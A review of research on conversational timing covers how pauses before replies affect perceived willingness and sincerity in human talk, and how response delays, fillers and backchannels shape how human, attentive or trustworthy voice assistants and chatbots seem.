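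The researchers defined a gap as time without words, so two friends laughing together for three seconds counted as a long gap. Some of what looks like comfortable silence was therefore laughter. Still, the study shows that the length of a gap has no fixed meaning. A two-second gap can be a sign of trouble between strangers or of a shared joke between friends, and observers can often tell which from what happens during it.

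### Willingness

Refusing an invitation can hurt someone, so people tend to soften a refusal. They may take a breath, say "well" or "um", thank the other person and give a reason. Linguists call the answer that goes along with a request or invitation "preferred" and the one that doesn't "dispreferred". The terms describe social convention, so when a host offers a guest the last chocolate, "yes" is the preferred answer even if the host hopes the guest says no.

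A delay gives the person who asked a chance to revise the question before the other person has to disagree. In one recorded call, a speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the speaker adds "Nothing special?", and the other person can now agree by saying "No".

Examples like this led many linguists to describe refusals as generally late. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) tested this idea on 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions in recorded telephone calls. It counted any reply that did not accept as a refusal, which gave 123 acceptances and 72 refusals.

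Most refusals came on time, with much the same most common timings as acceptances, and people about to refuse often took an audible breath before the other person had quite finished. But about 15% of refusals began more than 750 ms after the question, compared with 4% of acceptances. That is roughly 11 calls ending in refusal and 5 in acceptance. After a gap that long, the chance of a refusal was therefore about 69%, up from 37% overall, though the higher figure is based on very few cases.

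The opening of a reply was at least as informative as the silence before it. The chance of a refusal was 78% when the reply began with "well", 67% with "um", 60% with an audible breath, and 21% with none of these. Kendrick and Torreira also found that an unqualified "yes" was less likely after gaps of more than 300 ms. A slightly late reply is often a hesitant acceptance, such as agreeing to visit but mentioning a few things to do first.

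Listeners seem to have learned that a delayed reply can signal reluctance. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment from *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions* (Roberts, Francis and Morgan, 2006), in which people heard simulated telephone calls. One speaker asked for something, such as a ride, and the other always agreed ("Sure!") after 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. The longer the gap, the less willing listeners thought the second speaker was.

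In *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (2011), Roberts, Margutti and Takano repeated the experiment with speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in their home countries. They used the same three gaps in calls where the second speaker agreed to a request or with an opinion. Ratings fell as the gaps grew longer in all three languages. Average ratings also differed between the groups, which the researchers took as a sign that each language community expects a different degree of agreement. Longer delays may therefore lower ratings in many languages, but the same delay may sound more reluctant in one language than in another.

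*How Long is Too Long?* (Kohtz and Niebuhr, 2017), a small study with 28 German listeners, found that apparent willingness fell mainly once the gap passed 600 ms, the paper's "tolerance threshold". In the telephone calls, refusals start to outnumber acceptances at a similar gap length. The listeners' judgments also depended on the speed of the surrounding speech and on whether the gap contained silence, breathing or café noise, so 600 ms is better read as an approximate figure than a fixed limit.

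When a reply is delayed, listeners adjust their expectations before they hear the answer. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, took real questions from Dutch telephone calls and added "yes" or "no" after a gap of either 300 or 1,000 ms. They recorded the brain activity of 32 listeners, looking for a response that peaks about 400 ms after a word begins and is larger when the word fits expectations less well. After the 300 ms gap, "no" produced a larger response than "yes", but after 1,000 ms the difference disappeared.

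A late "no" was thus no longer surprising, but neither was a late "yes". The delay stopped listeners from expecting a yes without leading them to expect a no. In a questionnaire afterwards, only one participant reported noticing anything about the timing of the replies, which suggests that a gap can change what people expect without their being aware of it.

### Sincerity

The evidence on sincerity concerns much longer delays. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports fourteen experiments with 7,565 people from the United States, Britain and France. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether a slow answer sounds insincere, and a few found that it sounds more sincere. Ziano and Wang attribute the disagreement to small samples and designs that never varied the delay on its own.

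In their best-controlled experiment, 1,133 people listened to short recordings of someone saying either that they had liked a friend's cake or that they had not stolen money from an employer. The researchers inserted silence before the answer, so the voices and words stayed the same, and each participant heard only one length of delay. Participants rated the speaker's sincerity from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating fell compared with an immediate answer.

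| Delay (s) | Fall in sincerity rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.85 |

A one-second delay made no reliable difference to ratings. Longer delays had a larger effect, which levelled off at about five seconds. The length of the delay explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

The effect was larger on video. Ziano and Wang showed 562 people staged police interviews in which a suspect denied stealing money, either at once or after about five seconds. The delay lowered the average sincerity rating from 3.84 to 2.44, a difference of 1.08 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology study. Participants judged the quick suspects guilty 40% of the time and the slow ones 73%. However, viewers of the slow version also saw the suspect's face during the delay, so the actors' expressions may explain part of the extra effect.

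Other experiments used written stories. Readers rated a woman who waited two seconds before saying she had liked a film 0.68 standard deviations less sincere than one who answered immediately. This figure probably overstates the effect of the same delay in speech, because mentioning the wait in a story draws attention to it in a way that real conversation doesn't.

Ziano and Wang propose that people think a slow speaker is holding back the true answer or inventing another one. In their written stories, a delay of two or three seconds made readers more likely to suspect each of these. Ziano and Wang also tested the first suspicion without mentioning a delay. They told some readers that a woman seemed "to be suppressing another thought" when she said she liked a film, and her sincerity rating dropped from 4.97 to 3.31. This is weaker support than it looks, because saying that someone is suppressing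 a thought comes close to saying that she is insincere.

Better support comes from cases where the explanation predicts a smaller effect. If people distrust a delay because it gives the speaker time to invent something pleasant, they should mind it less when the answer is unpleasant. In one story, the reader's best friend tastes their cake and comments either at once or after 15 seconds. The delay lowered the friend's perceived sincerity by 0.81 standard deviations when the friend said the cake was really good, but by only 0.30 when the friend said it was really bad. Bögels and colleagues cite an example from 2013, when a council member asked Toronto's mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds before saying he had. The silence was a major focus of the news reports, but it gave people little reason to doubt the confession.

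People also forgive a delay that has an innocent explanation. A man who took ten seconds to deny having stolen some candy that day seemed much less sincere than one who denied it immediately. When the theft had supposedly happened ten years earlier, the difference was small and not statistically significant, presumably because readers thought he was trying to remember. The delay still counted against a man denying a murder from ten years earlier, since nobody would need time to remember that. This pattern was only just statistically significant, but it agrees with earlier work that Ziano and Wang cite, in which taking longer made people think better of a difficult decision and worse of an easy one.

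Finally, Ziano and Wang tested whether people could disregard the delay. They showed the police interviews to 567 people, then told half of them to ignore how quickly the suspect answered. Without this instruction, 74% of judgments of the slow female suspect were "guilty", compared with 28% for the quick one. With it, the figures were 59% and 34%, so the difference fell from 46 percentage points to 25. Results for the male suspect were similar. People can therefore partly discount a delay when asked. A warning before the videos might work better or worse.

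### Whether liars answer more slowly

Inferring dishonesty from a delayed reply would be reasonable if liars really were slower. Ziano and Wang review laboratory and field studies in which people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The usual explanation is that lying takes more mental work, because a liar has to hold back the true answer, make up a different one and keep both in mind. Participants in Ziano and Wang's own experiments imagined something similar.

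Even when lies come later than true answers on average, a delay is poor evidence that any one answer is a lie. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 of every 100 answers are lies, and that 40% of lies and 20% of true answers come late. There would be 4 late lies and 18 late true answers, so only 18% of late answers would be lies, compared with 10% of all answers.

The explanation also implies that delay should be least useful for catching liars who have rehearsed their story, since they don't need to invent it on the spot. An innocent person can be slow because they are distracted, speaking a second language or unsure of the facts. Bögels and colleagues note that people take longer to answer factual questions when they are less confident, and that listeners notice this. A late answer can therefore sound dishonest or merely uncertain, depending on what the listener thinks the speaker ought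 to know.

### When technology causes the delay

On a video call, a delayed reply is at least partly due to the call rather than the person. Route Fifty's *Got Zoom Fatigue?* (2021) describes two experiments on Zoom that University of Michigan psychologist Julie Boland and three undergraduates ran. In one, people answered recorded yes/no questions, and their response times more than tripled when the questions came over Zoom instead of from their own computer. In the other, pairs of friends talked freely in person and over Zoom. The average gap between speakers was 135 ms in person and 487 ms on Zoom. Speakers also took longer turns on Zoom, so they switched less often.

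If sound takes 30 to 50 ms to travel each way, the connection would add only 60 to 100 ms to the gap a speaker hears before a reply. The gap grew by about 350 ms, so people must also have been timing their replies differently. Boland's proposed explanation involves brain rhythms that follow the rate of speech and help people judge when to start. According to the University of Michigan, these rhythms would repeat every 100 to 150 ms, and natural speech already strains them, so even 30 to 50 ms of lag would be too much. People would then have to time their replies in slower, less automatic ways. Boland's experiments measured the disruption, not the brain rhythms, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

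Corps suggests that such delays make video calls less enjoyable because people hear them as signs of reluctance. That is plausible but goes beyond what Boland measured. The average of 487 ms is still below the 600 ms at which German listeners began to doubt a speaker's willingness, though more individual gaps will pass that point as the average rises. Callers also know that a lagging connection can cause a delay. Judging by Ziano and Wang's results, knowing this should reduce the effect but not remove it.

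### What this predicts for a machine

If people judge a machine's timing as they judge each other's, cutting its response time from about a second, which is typical of current voice systems, to 400 ms should make it seem more attentive and more willing to help. The change should do little to make it seem more sincere, since listeners did not reliably distinguish an immediate answer from one that came a second later. A machine that takes more than two seconds to answer a simple question should begin to sound evasive, especially when its answer is one the user would like to hear. The same delay should do less harm after a difficult question, because the user can attribute the delay to effort.

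Users will probably draw these conclusions even when a slow server causes the delay, and a notice explaining the delay will probably help only partly. Quick replies are also likely to mislead users, by making a machine seem to have listened closely when its developers have only shortened the silence it waits for before replying.

This prediction depends on whether people interpret a machine's delays as they do a person's, which only experiments with machines can settle. It would fail if, for example, the delays that made human speakers seem insincere did not change listeners' opinion of a synthetic voice.

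## Does human-like timing make a machine seem human?

A machine's timing can resemble a person's in three ways: it can reply quickly, vary its delay with what the user has said, as people do when they take longer to answer a hard question, and use fillers such as "um" or backchannels such as "mhmm". Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a voice assistant that says "hmm, let's see" and then takes five seconds to answer uses a filler but is slow.

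Researchers often measure or change several features of a voice assistant at once. In *DuplexGen* (2026), raters listened to synthetic conversations and gave a single score out of five for how natural an AI assistant's turn-taking, backchannels and interruptions sounded. A low score could mean the assistant replied late or said "uh-huh" at the wrong moment. *Beyond Words* (2026) compares three versions of a voice interface with delays of 0, 4.5 and 9 seconds, but the versions also differ in voice quality and in the length and style of their answers.

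Voice quality is a serious confound because it affects how human a machine seems even when researchers don't deliberately change the timing. In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), 785 people each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant. The script was always the same, but the assistant had one of four voices and was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot. Both voice and body affected how human the assistant seemed, but neither affected how much people trusted it.

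In most of the experiments below, people knew they were dealing with a machine. The results are therefore about how lifelike or attentive it seemed, and are little evidence of whether timing could make someone mistake it for a person.

### Faster spoken replies

Most earlier work on slow conversational machines used scripted exchanges, hidden human operators or recordings. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people instead talked freely with characters controlled by a language model. The 54 participants, recruited at a university, wore virtual-reality headsets and met nine characters in a store, a hotel and a museum. Their tasks included returning a shirt and checking in to a room that wasn't ready.

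The characters replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character did one of three things:

- It stood facing the participant and made no sound.
- It showed a spinning icon above its head and played a processing sound.
- It made a thinking gesture, such as touching its chin, and said something like "Hmm, let's see...".

Each participant experienced all nine combinations, one per character, and the researchers rotated the combinations so that no character was always slow. After each conversation, participants rated how quickly the character had responded, how competent it seemed, their impression of it, how absorbed and how uncomfortable they had felt, and whether they would talk to it again.

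Delay had a large effect on perceived speed and much smaller effects on the other five ratings. When the characters waited silently, those that took 6.5 seconds to reply were rated worse on every question than those that took 1.5 seconds. Between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, however, the only reliable difference was that participants noticed the slower reply. Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds damage the experience. Their data fit that conclusion, but they tested only three delays, so they can't locate a threshold precisely.

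Participants also chose their favourite and least favourite of the nine characters. If delay had made no difference, about 18 people would have chosen a character at each speed.

| Delay (s) | Favourite | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 | 9 |
| 4.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 | 11 | 33 |

Speed clearly helped, but 23 of the 54 participants preferred a character that took at least four seconds to respond, and one described their least favourite character as "fast but creepy".

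The thinking gestures and phrases made the wait seem shorter at 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, but made no significant difference at 1.5 seconds. They did not reliably improve any other rating compared with silence at the same delay. The icon and processing sound had no significant effect on any rating. But after watching a video of all three options, 35 participants ranked the human-like fillers first for future systems, 12 the icon and sound, and 7 the silent wait. Participants were also more willing to use the slowest system if it had fillers. These preferences may overstate how much fillers improve people's experience.

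The closest evidence on human-likeness is in participants' written comments, because the experiment didn't include a scale for it. When they explained their favourite, 38 mentioned how natural or relatable the conversation was and 25 mentioned speed. When they explained their least favourite, 22 mentioned slowness, 20 unnaturalness and 20 a lack of movement during the wait. One called a character "the most robot like" and gave its delayed responses as a reason. Some people evidently associate slowness with machines, but the comments can't show how much of the unnaturalness came from delay.

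### Delays below one second

Maslych and colleagues' fastest characters were slower than many current voice systems. Their delay was 1.5 seconds, the shortest the equipment allowed, measured from when the participant pressed a button to stop recording, not from the end of speech. The experiment therefore shows that slow machines annoy people, but not whether a machine that replies after 200 ms seems more human than one that replies after 800 ms, which is closer to the choice engineers now face.

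Most experiments on talking machines have compared delays of whole seconds, and there is reason to doubt that their results extrapolate linearly to shorter ones. Toshiyuki Shiwa and colleagues (2008), in *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?*, found that people talking to a robot liked a one-second delay best, ahead of an immediate reply. Maslych and colleagues cite similar findings for text chatbots, where users preferred a short delay to none because it seemed more realistic. These findings are mostly about preference rather than human-likeness, and people can't write a reply instantly, though they normally speak one after 200 ms. Still, the findings suggest that the most human-seeming delay isn't always the shortest.

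The closest evidence for the sub-second range is still Templeton and colleagues' experiment with edited gaps, but its speakers were human, and listeners judged how the two got on, not whether either sounded like a person. A direct test would keep a synthetic voice and its words the same, vary only the response delay between, say, 200 and 800 ms, and ask the person talking to it how human it seemed.

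People's own timing may indirectly show whether a machine seems human to them. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), language learners took an average of 0.61 seconds to start speaking after an AI finished, compared with 0.32 seconds after a human partner. They also spoke for less of the session (37% rather than 48%). They may not have been treating the AI as they would a person, but the paper's simpler explanation is that the AI's turns were longer and contained more information, so learners needed more time to reply.

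### Delays that depend on what the user says

Fast replies can still lack the variation of human ones. *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (2026) compares television dialogue with conversations from NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn documents into podcast-style discussions between two synthetic voices. The median gaps between the synthetic speakers were about 287 to 310 ms for the most common kinds of speaker change. These gaps are well within the human range, but the paper describes them as "machine-regular" and unaffected by context. The measurements don't show whether listeners notice the regularity.

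The best-known early test of varied delays used text. In *Faster Is Not Always Better*, Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues (2018) had people chat with a customer-service bot that either answered almost instantly or waited longer when the messages were more complex. The bot with the delays seemed more human, gave a stronger sense of social presence and left people more satisfied. However, no group had a constant delay, so the benefit could have come from the variation or just from the longer overall wait. Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) later found that a delay had opposite effects on people who had used chatbots before and people who hadn't, so the 2018 result may not hold for today's more experienced users.

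In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten videos of real or simulated counselling sessions, noting when the counsellors stayed silent, for how long and why. From 289 examples they derived eight rules for a text chatbot meant to offer emotional support. The table shows when each rule applies, how long the silence should last, and how many times the chatbot used the rule in their experiment.

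| What the user does | Silence (s) | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly for information or an answer | 0 | 94 |
| Wants an experience or feeling acknowledged | 1–2 | 70 |
| Says something vague or contradictory | 2–3 | 103 |
| Trails off | 2–3 | 41 |
| States a rigid belief, such as "people like me just don't succeed" | 2–3 | 35 |
| Seems stuck in blame or hopelessness | 5–6 | 60 |
| Is still immersed in the emotion of a story | 3–15 | 15 |
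| Keeps returning to something intense or painful | 3–16 | 8 |

For each message, the language model GPT-4o chose the rule that fitted best. The system then wrote a reply in the style the rule prescribed and added the silence, usually before the reply but sometimes in the middle of it. Two researchers who later read the conversations agreed with the chosen rule 86% of the time. The very long silences in the last two rows were rare, occurring in 23 of 426 replies, and about 80% of replies had a deliberate silence of three seconds or less.

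The experiment had 50 participants. Half used this chatbot, and half used a version that answered as soon as it could. Everyone discussed an imagined career problem and an imagined relationship problem, for at least ten minutes each, and rated the chatbot after each conversation.

Participants rated the paced chatbot as more human than the fast one for both problems, using five pairs of words such as "mechanic/humanlike" and "artificial/lifelike". For the career problem, the test statistics imply about a 71% chance that a randomly chosen user of the paced chatbot would rate it as more human than a randomly chosen user of the fast one would rate theirs, where 50% would mean no difference. For the relationship problem, the chance was 67%. Participants also found the paced conversations smoother and more interactive. Affective trust and the feeling of being listened to were higher only for the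 career problem, where affective trust was 5.45 out of 7 for the paced chatbot and 4.73 for the fast one. Cognitive trust didn't differ reliably for either problem.

In interviews, several people described the silences in physical terms. One compared them to "a sigh or a small breath", and another imagined a friend's comforting pat. Others expected a computer to be fast and took the wait as a sign of a weak model or a fault. One said that an AI that is still slow hasn't "even put in the effort". Silence can therefore make a machine seem either more human or defective, depending on what the user expects.

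These results are the most direct evidence that varied timing can make a machine seem human, but they are limited, mainly because the two chatbots differed in more than timing. The fast chatbot had a general instruction to be supportive, while the paced one also had instructions for each situation, such as inviting the user to say more or suggesting a more hopeful view. For users in great distress, it began with a breathing exercise. Any of these differences could make a chatbot seem more human at any speed.

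Jiang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from different chatbots were about as similar to each other as replies from the same one. But that measure mostly reflects the topic and could easily miss a warmer tone or an extra question.

The paced chatbot's replies seem to have differed in more than timing, because people exchanged far more messages with it. Longer pauses alone should have left room for fewer messages in a conversation of similar length. The paced chatbot probably wrote shorter replies or asked more questions, although people may also have chosen to talk for longer.

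The paced chatbot also told users how to interpret its silences. While it waited, a status line could read "Assistant is reflecting quietly", whereas the fast chatbot showed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". The "reflecting" label may itself make a chatbot seem more human. A better control would use the same instructions and status lines but insert the silences at random. If people still preferred the version whose silences fitted their messages, timing would be the likely cause.

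The results also call for some caution because Jiang and colleagues compared six ratings for each of two problems. After a strict correction for these twelve comparisons, only the difference in interactivity would remain significant, and that rating came from a single question about the chatbot's "response pace". Several of the questions about smoothness, listening and affective trust also mentioned pace, which may have prompted people to give it credit. The human-likeness scale did not mention pace, so it avoids this problem.

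Jiang and colleagues also report that the paced chatbot led people to disclose more about themselves, based on their greater use of emotional words and words such as "I" and "my". These word counts are totals, so they would tend to rise with the number of messages. The result for emotional words is also doubtful. Its test statistic and effect size imply that the analysis included 47 people rather than 50, and an ordinary two-sided test with 47 people gives a p-value of about 0.08, not the reported 0.04.

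Finally, the experiment used text, and all the participants had an East Asian cultural background. Jiang and colleagues warn that a three-second silence that works in a chat window may sound like a lost connection on a voice call. They suggest that a voice assistant could combine a filler such as "Well..." with a short pause, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

### Machines that say "um"

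Fillers are an obvious way to make synthetic speech sound more human, because people use them constantly. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, tested this with a voice they had built from recordings of spontaneous Irish speech. Participants in Ireland played an online game in which they and the voice took turns naming pictures for each other to find. For 26 participants, the voice began its descriptions with "uh, um", and for the other 30 it spoke fluently. Participants rated the voice before and after the game.

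The fillers had no significant effect on how human the voice seemed. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that adding "um" is enough. The experiment tested only this one kind of hesitation, always at the start, in recorded speech that couldn't respond to participants. More varied hesitations in a live conversation might work better.

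The fluent voice's ratings for competence and dependability fell during the game, while the hesitant voice's stayed about the same. Jacka and colleagues had expected hesitation to make the voice seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation may have seemed appropriate because the game was uncertain, with each player able to see some pictures that the other couldn't. If so, the benefit might disappear when a user asks a question that the machine should be able to answer with certainty.

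Other studies find that fillers have drawbacks. The review *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes work in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with fillers in the middle of a sentence. It also describes a 2009 experiment by Pfeifer and Bickmore in which an animated character said "uh" and "um". Some participants thought this made the conversation more natural, while others thought a machine should speak fluently. Maslych and colleagues cite evidence that simple fillers can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, but that longer ones such as "let me think", with a matching gesture, can ease a wait without these drawbacks.

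The most famous example of human-like timing in voice AI is Google Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses and said "um" as it spoke. It could pass for a human caller, but this doesn't show what the fillers contributed, because Duplex also had a very natural voice and a narrow task, and the people who answered had no reason to expect a machine.

### Machines that say "mhmm"

Backchannels could make a machine seem attentive even if it isn't processing what it hears. Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) tested a close version of this in *Alexa as an Active Listener*. They had 40 people answer questions about their work, goals and relationships aloud to an Amazon smart speaker. For half of them, the speaker softly said "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" after preset silences of 7 to 50 seconds, without processing their speech.

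People nevertheless rated the speaker as a better listener when it made these sounds, at 3.91 out of 10 compared with 2.56. One participant said it had responded "like it was a real person". The computers-as-social-actors account predicts this kind of automatic social response. Both listening scores are low, however, and people also found the speaker more irritating when it made the sounds, at 3.70 compared with 2.25. One participant found an "okay" jarring because something seemed to have triggered the device accidentally.

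The sounds didn't lead people to talk for longer or feel more emotional support. Cho and colleagues do report an indirect benefit, because people who felt more listened to also felt more supported. But that link could arise because some people rate everything about a device more generously.

A more recent experiment found no benefit even on average. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, had 36 people aged 18 to 25 talk about stressful events with a female avatar on a screen. Each person spoke for 5 to 8 minutes with each of three versions: one that stood still, one that nodded and gestured, and one that nodded, gestured and said "mhm". The same language model wrote the replies for all three, and the avatar answered only after the participant clicked a button, so the versions didn't differ in how they took turns.

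Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement were similar for all three avatars. Fourteen people preferred the one that nodded, 12 the still one and 8 the one that said "mhm", while 2 noticed no difference. Thirteen people said they appreciated the "mhm" as a sign of attention. Fifteen had mixed or negative views of it, and one described "constantly getting cut off".

Poor timing explains part of this reaction. The avatar gave about eight backchannels a minute, a rate taken from recordings of young adults, but it didn't copy where people place them. Its timing was partly random and ignored what the person was saying. People fit their backchannels to the speech, saying "mhm" after the end of a thought rather than interrupting in the middle of one.

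Better timing wouldn't resolve every complaint, though. One participant said the sound made the avatar seem "more synthetic since I knew this wasn't honest feedback", and another found it too close to human behaviour. They objected to a machine pretending to listen, so a perfectly timed "mhm" might bother them just as much.

Experiments with robots also suggest that what a machine says matters more than its listening noises. In *Empathic Grounding* (2024), only 3 of 8 people who spoke to a robot with plain backchannels mentioned feeling heard, compared with all 9 who spoke to a version that responded to their emotions. One person in the first group said it seemed to be "recording" more than listening, and 6 of the 8 said it interrupted them. The groups are tiny, but the contrast is large. *Robot Duck Debugging* (2023) compared a robot that followed simple rules for nodding and making listening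 sounds with one that had learned these behaviours from data. People found neither robot significantly more competent, warm or discomforting than the other.

The effect of a backchannel may also depend on the machine's apparent character. *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026) describes mock job interviews with a robot that was either supportive or challenging and gave either active or negative backchannels. Compared with negative backchannels, active ones made the supportive robot seem more socially present (6.07 vs. 5.09) but the challenging robot less so (5.02 vs. 5.61). The result was only just statistically significant. If it holds up, adding "mhmm" to a voice assistant won't always make it seem more human, because an encouraging sound from an otherwise hostile interviewer may seem false.

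Several of these machines produced backchannels on a schedule or from simple rules, whereas GPT-Live chooses when to say "mhmm" while it processes the user's speech. It should interrupt less, so it may not cause the irritation that Cho and colleagues measured. But people thought a device was listening even when it only played sounds on a timer. Well-timed sounds would probably strengthen that impression, whether or not the system's answer showed that it had understood.

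## Does response speed change trust in a machine's answers?

Users may not believe a machine just because it seems attentive. Research on people supports two opposite predictions about how delay affects trust in a machine's answers. Slow answers should seem insincere if users judge the machine as they judge a person who hesitates before a compliment or a denial, but better thought out if users take the delay as a sign of effort.

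The second prediction comes from the effort heuristic, people's habit of judging a result by the work they think went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. Some heard that the first had taken 18 hours and the second 4, and others heard the reverse. Both groups thought more highly of the painting that had supposedly taken longer.

What a human speaker's pause suggests seems to depend on the task: doubt before a personal choice, but care during difficult work. A computer's slow response may also mean that it is faulty.

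### Slow predictions from an algorithm

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In a typical study, participants imagined working as sales officers and read a series of sales forecasts, each from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read a short description of each forecast's speed, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", without experiencing the wait themselves.

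The table shows how accurate the forecasts seemed to the 486 people in the third study, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Taking longer helped the colleague a lot and hurt the algorithm slightly. The first two studies, with about 300 people each, found effects in the same directions, which extended to whether people would use the forecast themselves. The large benefit for the colleague is probably inflated, because the third study's question reminded people of the delay just before they answered. Without that reminder, the benefit was less than a third as large. The penalty for the algorithm was small in all three studies, at 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

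Most participants (81%) thought forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and almost as many (79%) thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed a slow forecast had taken more effort, whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm. When they thought a colleague had worked harder, they also rated the forecast as more accurate, but they didn't do the same for the algorithm. This explains why slowness didn't help the algorithm, but not why it hurt. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may have suspected a bug, but they didn't test this.

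Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty directly. Participants learned that a prediction was easy because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult because only one or two were. When the task was difficult, slow predictions seemed more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, slow predictions seemed less accurate in one study and no different in the other.

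Efendić and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than whether the source is a human or an algorithm, but their figures only partly support this. With difficulty controlled, speed still affected humans and algorithms differently in both studies, and responding slowly clearly helped human colleagues but not algorithms. A prediction that is difficult because information is missing also differs from one that needs a long calculation, since extra computing time can't supply the missing information.

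In another study, the penalty for slow answers grew with experience. The study had 236 people rate twelve real football predictions from an algorithm that was either always quick or always slow. They rated the quick algorithm 0.44 points higher than the slow one on the first prediction and 0.78 points higher on the last. People who use the same assistant every day might therefore become more sensitive to its delays than a single session suggests.

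Slow responses seem to reduce trust in an algorithm more than quick responses increase it. When 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard an algorithm's forecast and ask a colleague instead, the average was 3.90 out of 7 for slow forecasts and 3.48 for quick ones. A separate group of 50 who learned nothing about speed averaged 3.54, close to the quick-forecast average. People apparently assume that an algorithm is fast unless they learn otherwise.

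The last study used bets to measure reliance. It showed 200 people twelve football predictions, each labelled with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They bet on three and earned five pence for each one that came true. Quick predictions received 63.5% of the bets, compared with the roughly 50% expected if speed made no difference. The share was 67.6% among Americans and 59.3% among Britons, who knew the league better, so people may rely on speed more when they know less about the subject. But the stakes were tiny, and people are more likely to use response time as a tie-breaker when it is printed beside each prediction.

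The penalty for slow answers isn't universal either. In a supplementary study, participants thought slow predictions were more accurate even from an algorithm, when its expertise was only average.

### Slow answers from a chatbot

People do sometimes rate a slow machine more highly after waiting for it themselves. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults completed three tasks with a text chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Some participants created things, such as a slogan, and others sought advice, for example on a friend's career change. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

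People rated answers that arrived after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that arrived after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the 2-second answers as less useful than the 9-second ones (6.19 compared with 6.44). Delay had no reliable effect on whether people trusted the information, how clear or relevant they found the chatbot, or how accurately they thought it understood the task. It also didn't change how many requests they sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

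The differences are small. The thoughtfulness ratings at 2 and 9 seconds are about 0.3 standard deviations apart. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the thoughtfulness result would be borderline and the usefulness result would no longer be significant.

Participants' comments support the effort explanation. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described the chatbot as thinking or processing, but 63 said the delay made little or no difference. Others suspected a fault, especially after the longest waits. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice wondered "if my internet cut off".

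Even the quickest answers in the experiment took 2 seconds, which is slow for a conversation. The results therefore can't show whether a voice assistant that replies after 300 ms seems less thoughtful than one that takes a second.

### Time for the user to think

A delay might also affect trust by giving the user time to think, regardless of what it suggests about the machine. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) examines whether waiting helps people judge an algorithm's advice. Park's master's thesis on the same question, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person experiments in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help.

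When algorithms responded more slowly, people followed the good ones more and the bad ones somewhat less, so the delay did not simply increase trust. If it had only made the algorithms look hard-working, people should have followed the bad ones more too. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

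The same benefit may be harder to get from speech. Someone looking at a picture can keep working on it during a wait, while someone in a conversation may spend the silence wondering whether the machine heard them. A filler such as "let me see" would reassure them but might also interrupt their thinking.

### Belief in written and spoken answers

In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) tested the same delays in text and speech. Participants asked a simulated AI 100 questions and decided whether they believed each answer. The answers were written in advance, and participants knew that half were wrong. One wrong answer named Saturn, rather than Jupiter, as the planet with the shortest day.

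In the text version, 36 people clicked a button to send each question and watched three moving dots until the answer appeared. In the voice version, 34 others read each question aloud, pressed a button when they finished, and heard a synthetic voice reply. The delay before each answer was either 400 ms or 6 seconds. Half the questions were simple and asked for a fact, and half were complex and asked for an explanation. Lavnikevich predicted that people would believe quick answers more when the question was simple and slow answers more when it was complex.

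The table shows the percentage of answers that participants believed.

| Version and type of question | After 400 ms | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| Text, complex | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Voice, simple | 67.0 | 65.4 |
| Voice, complex | 71.7 | 68.7 |

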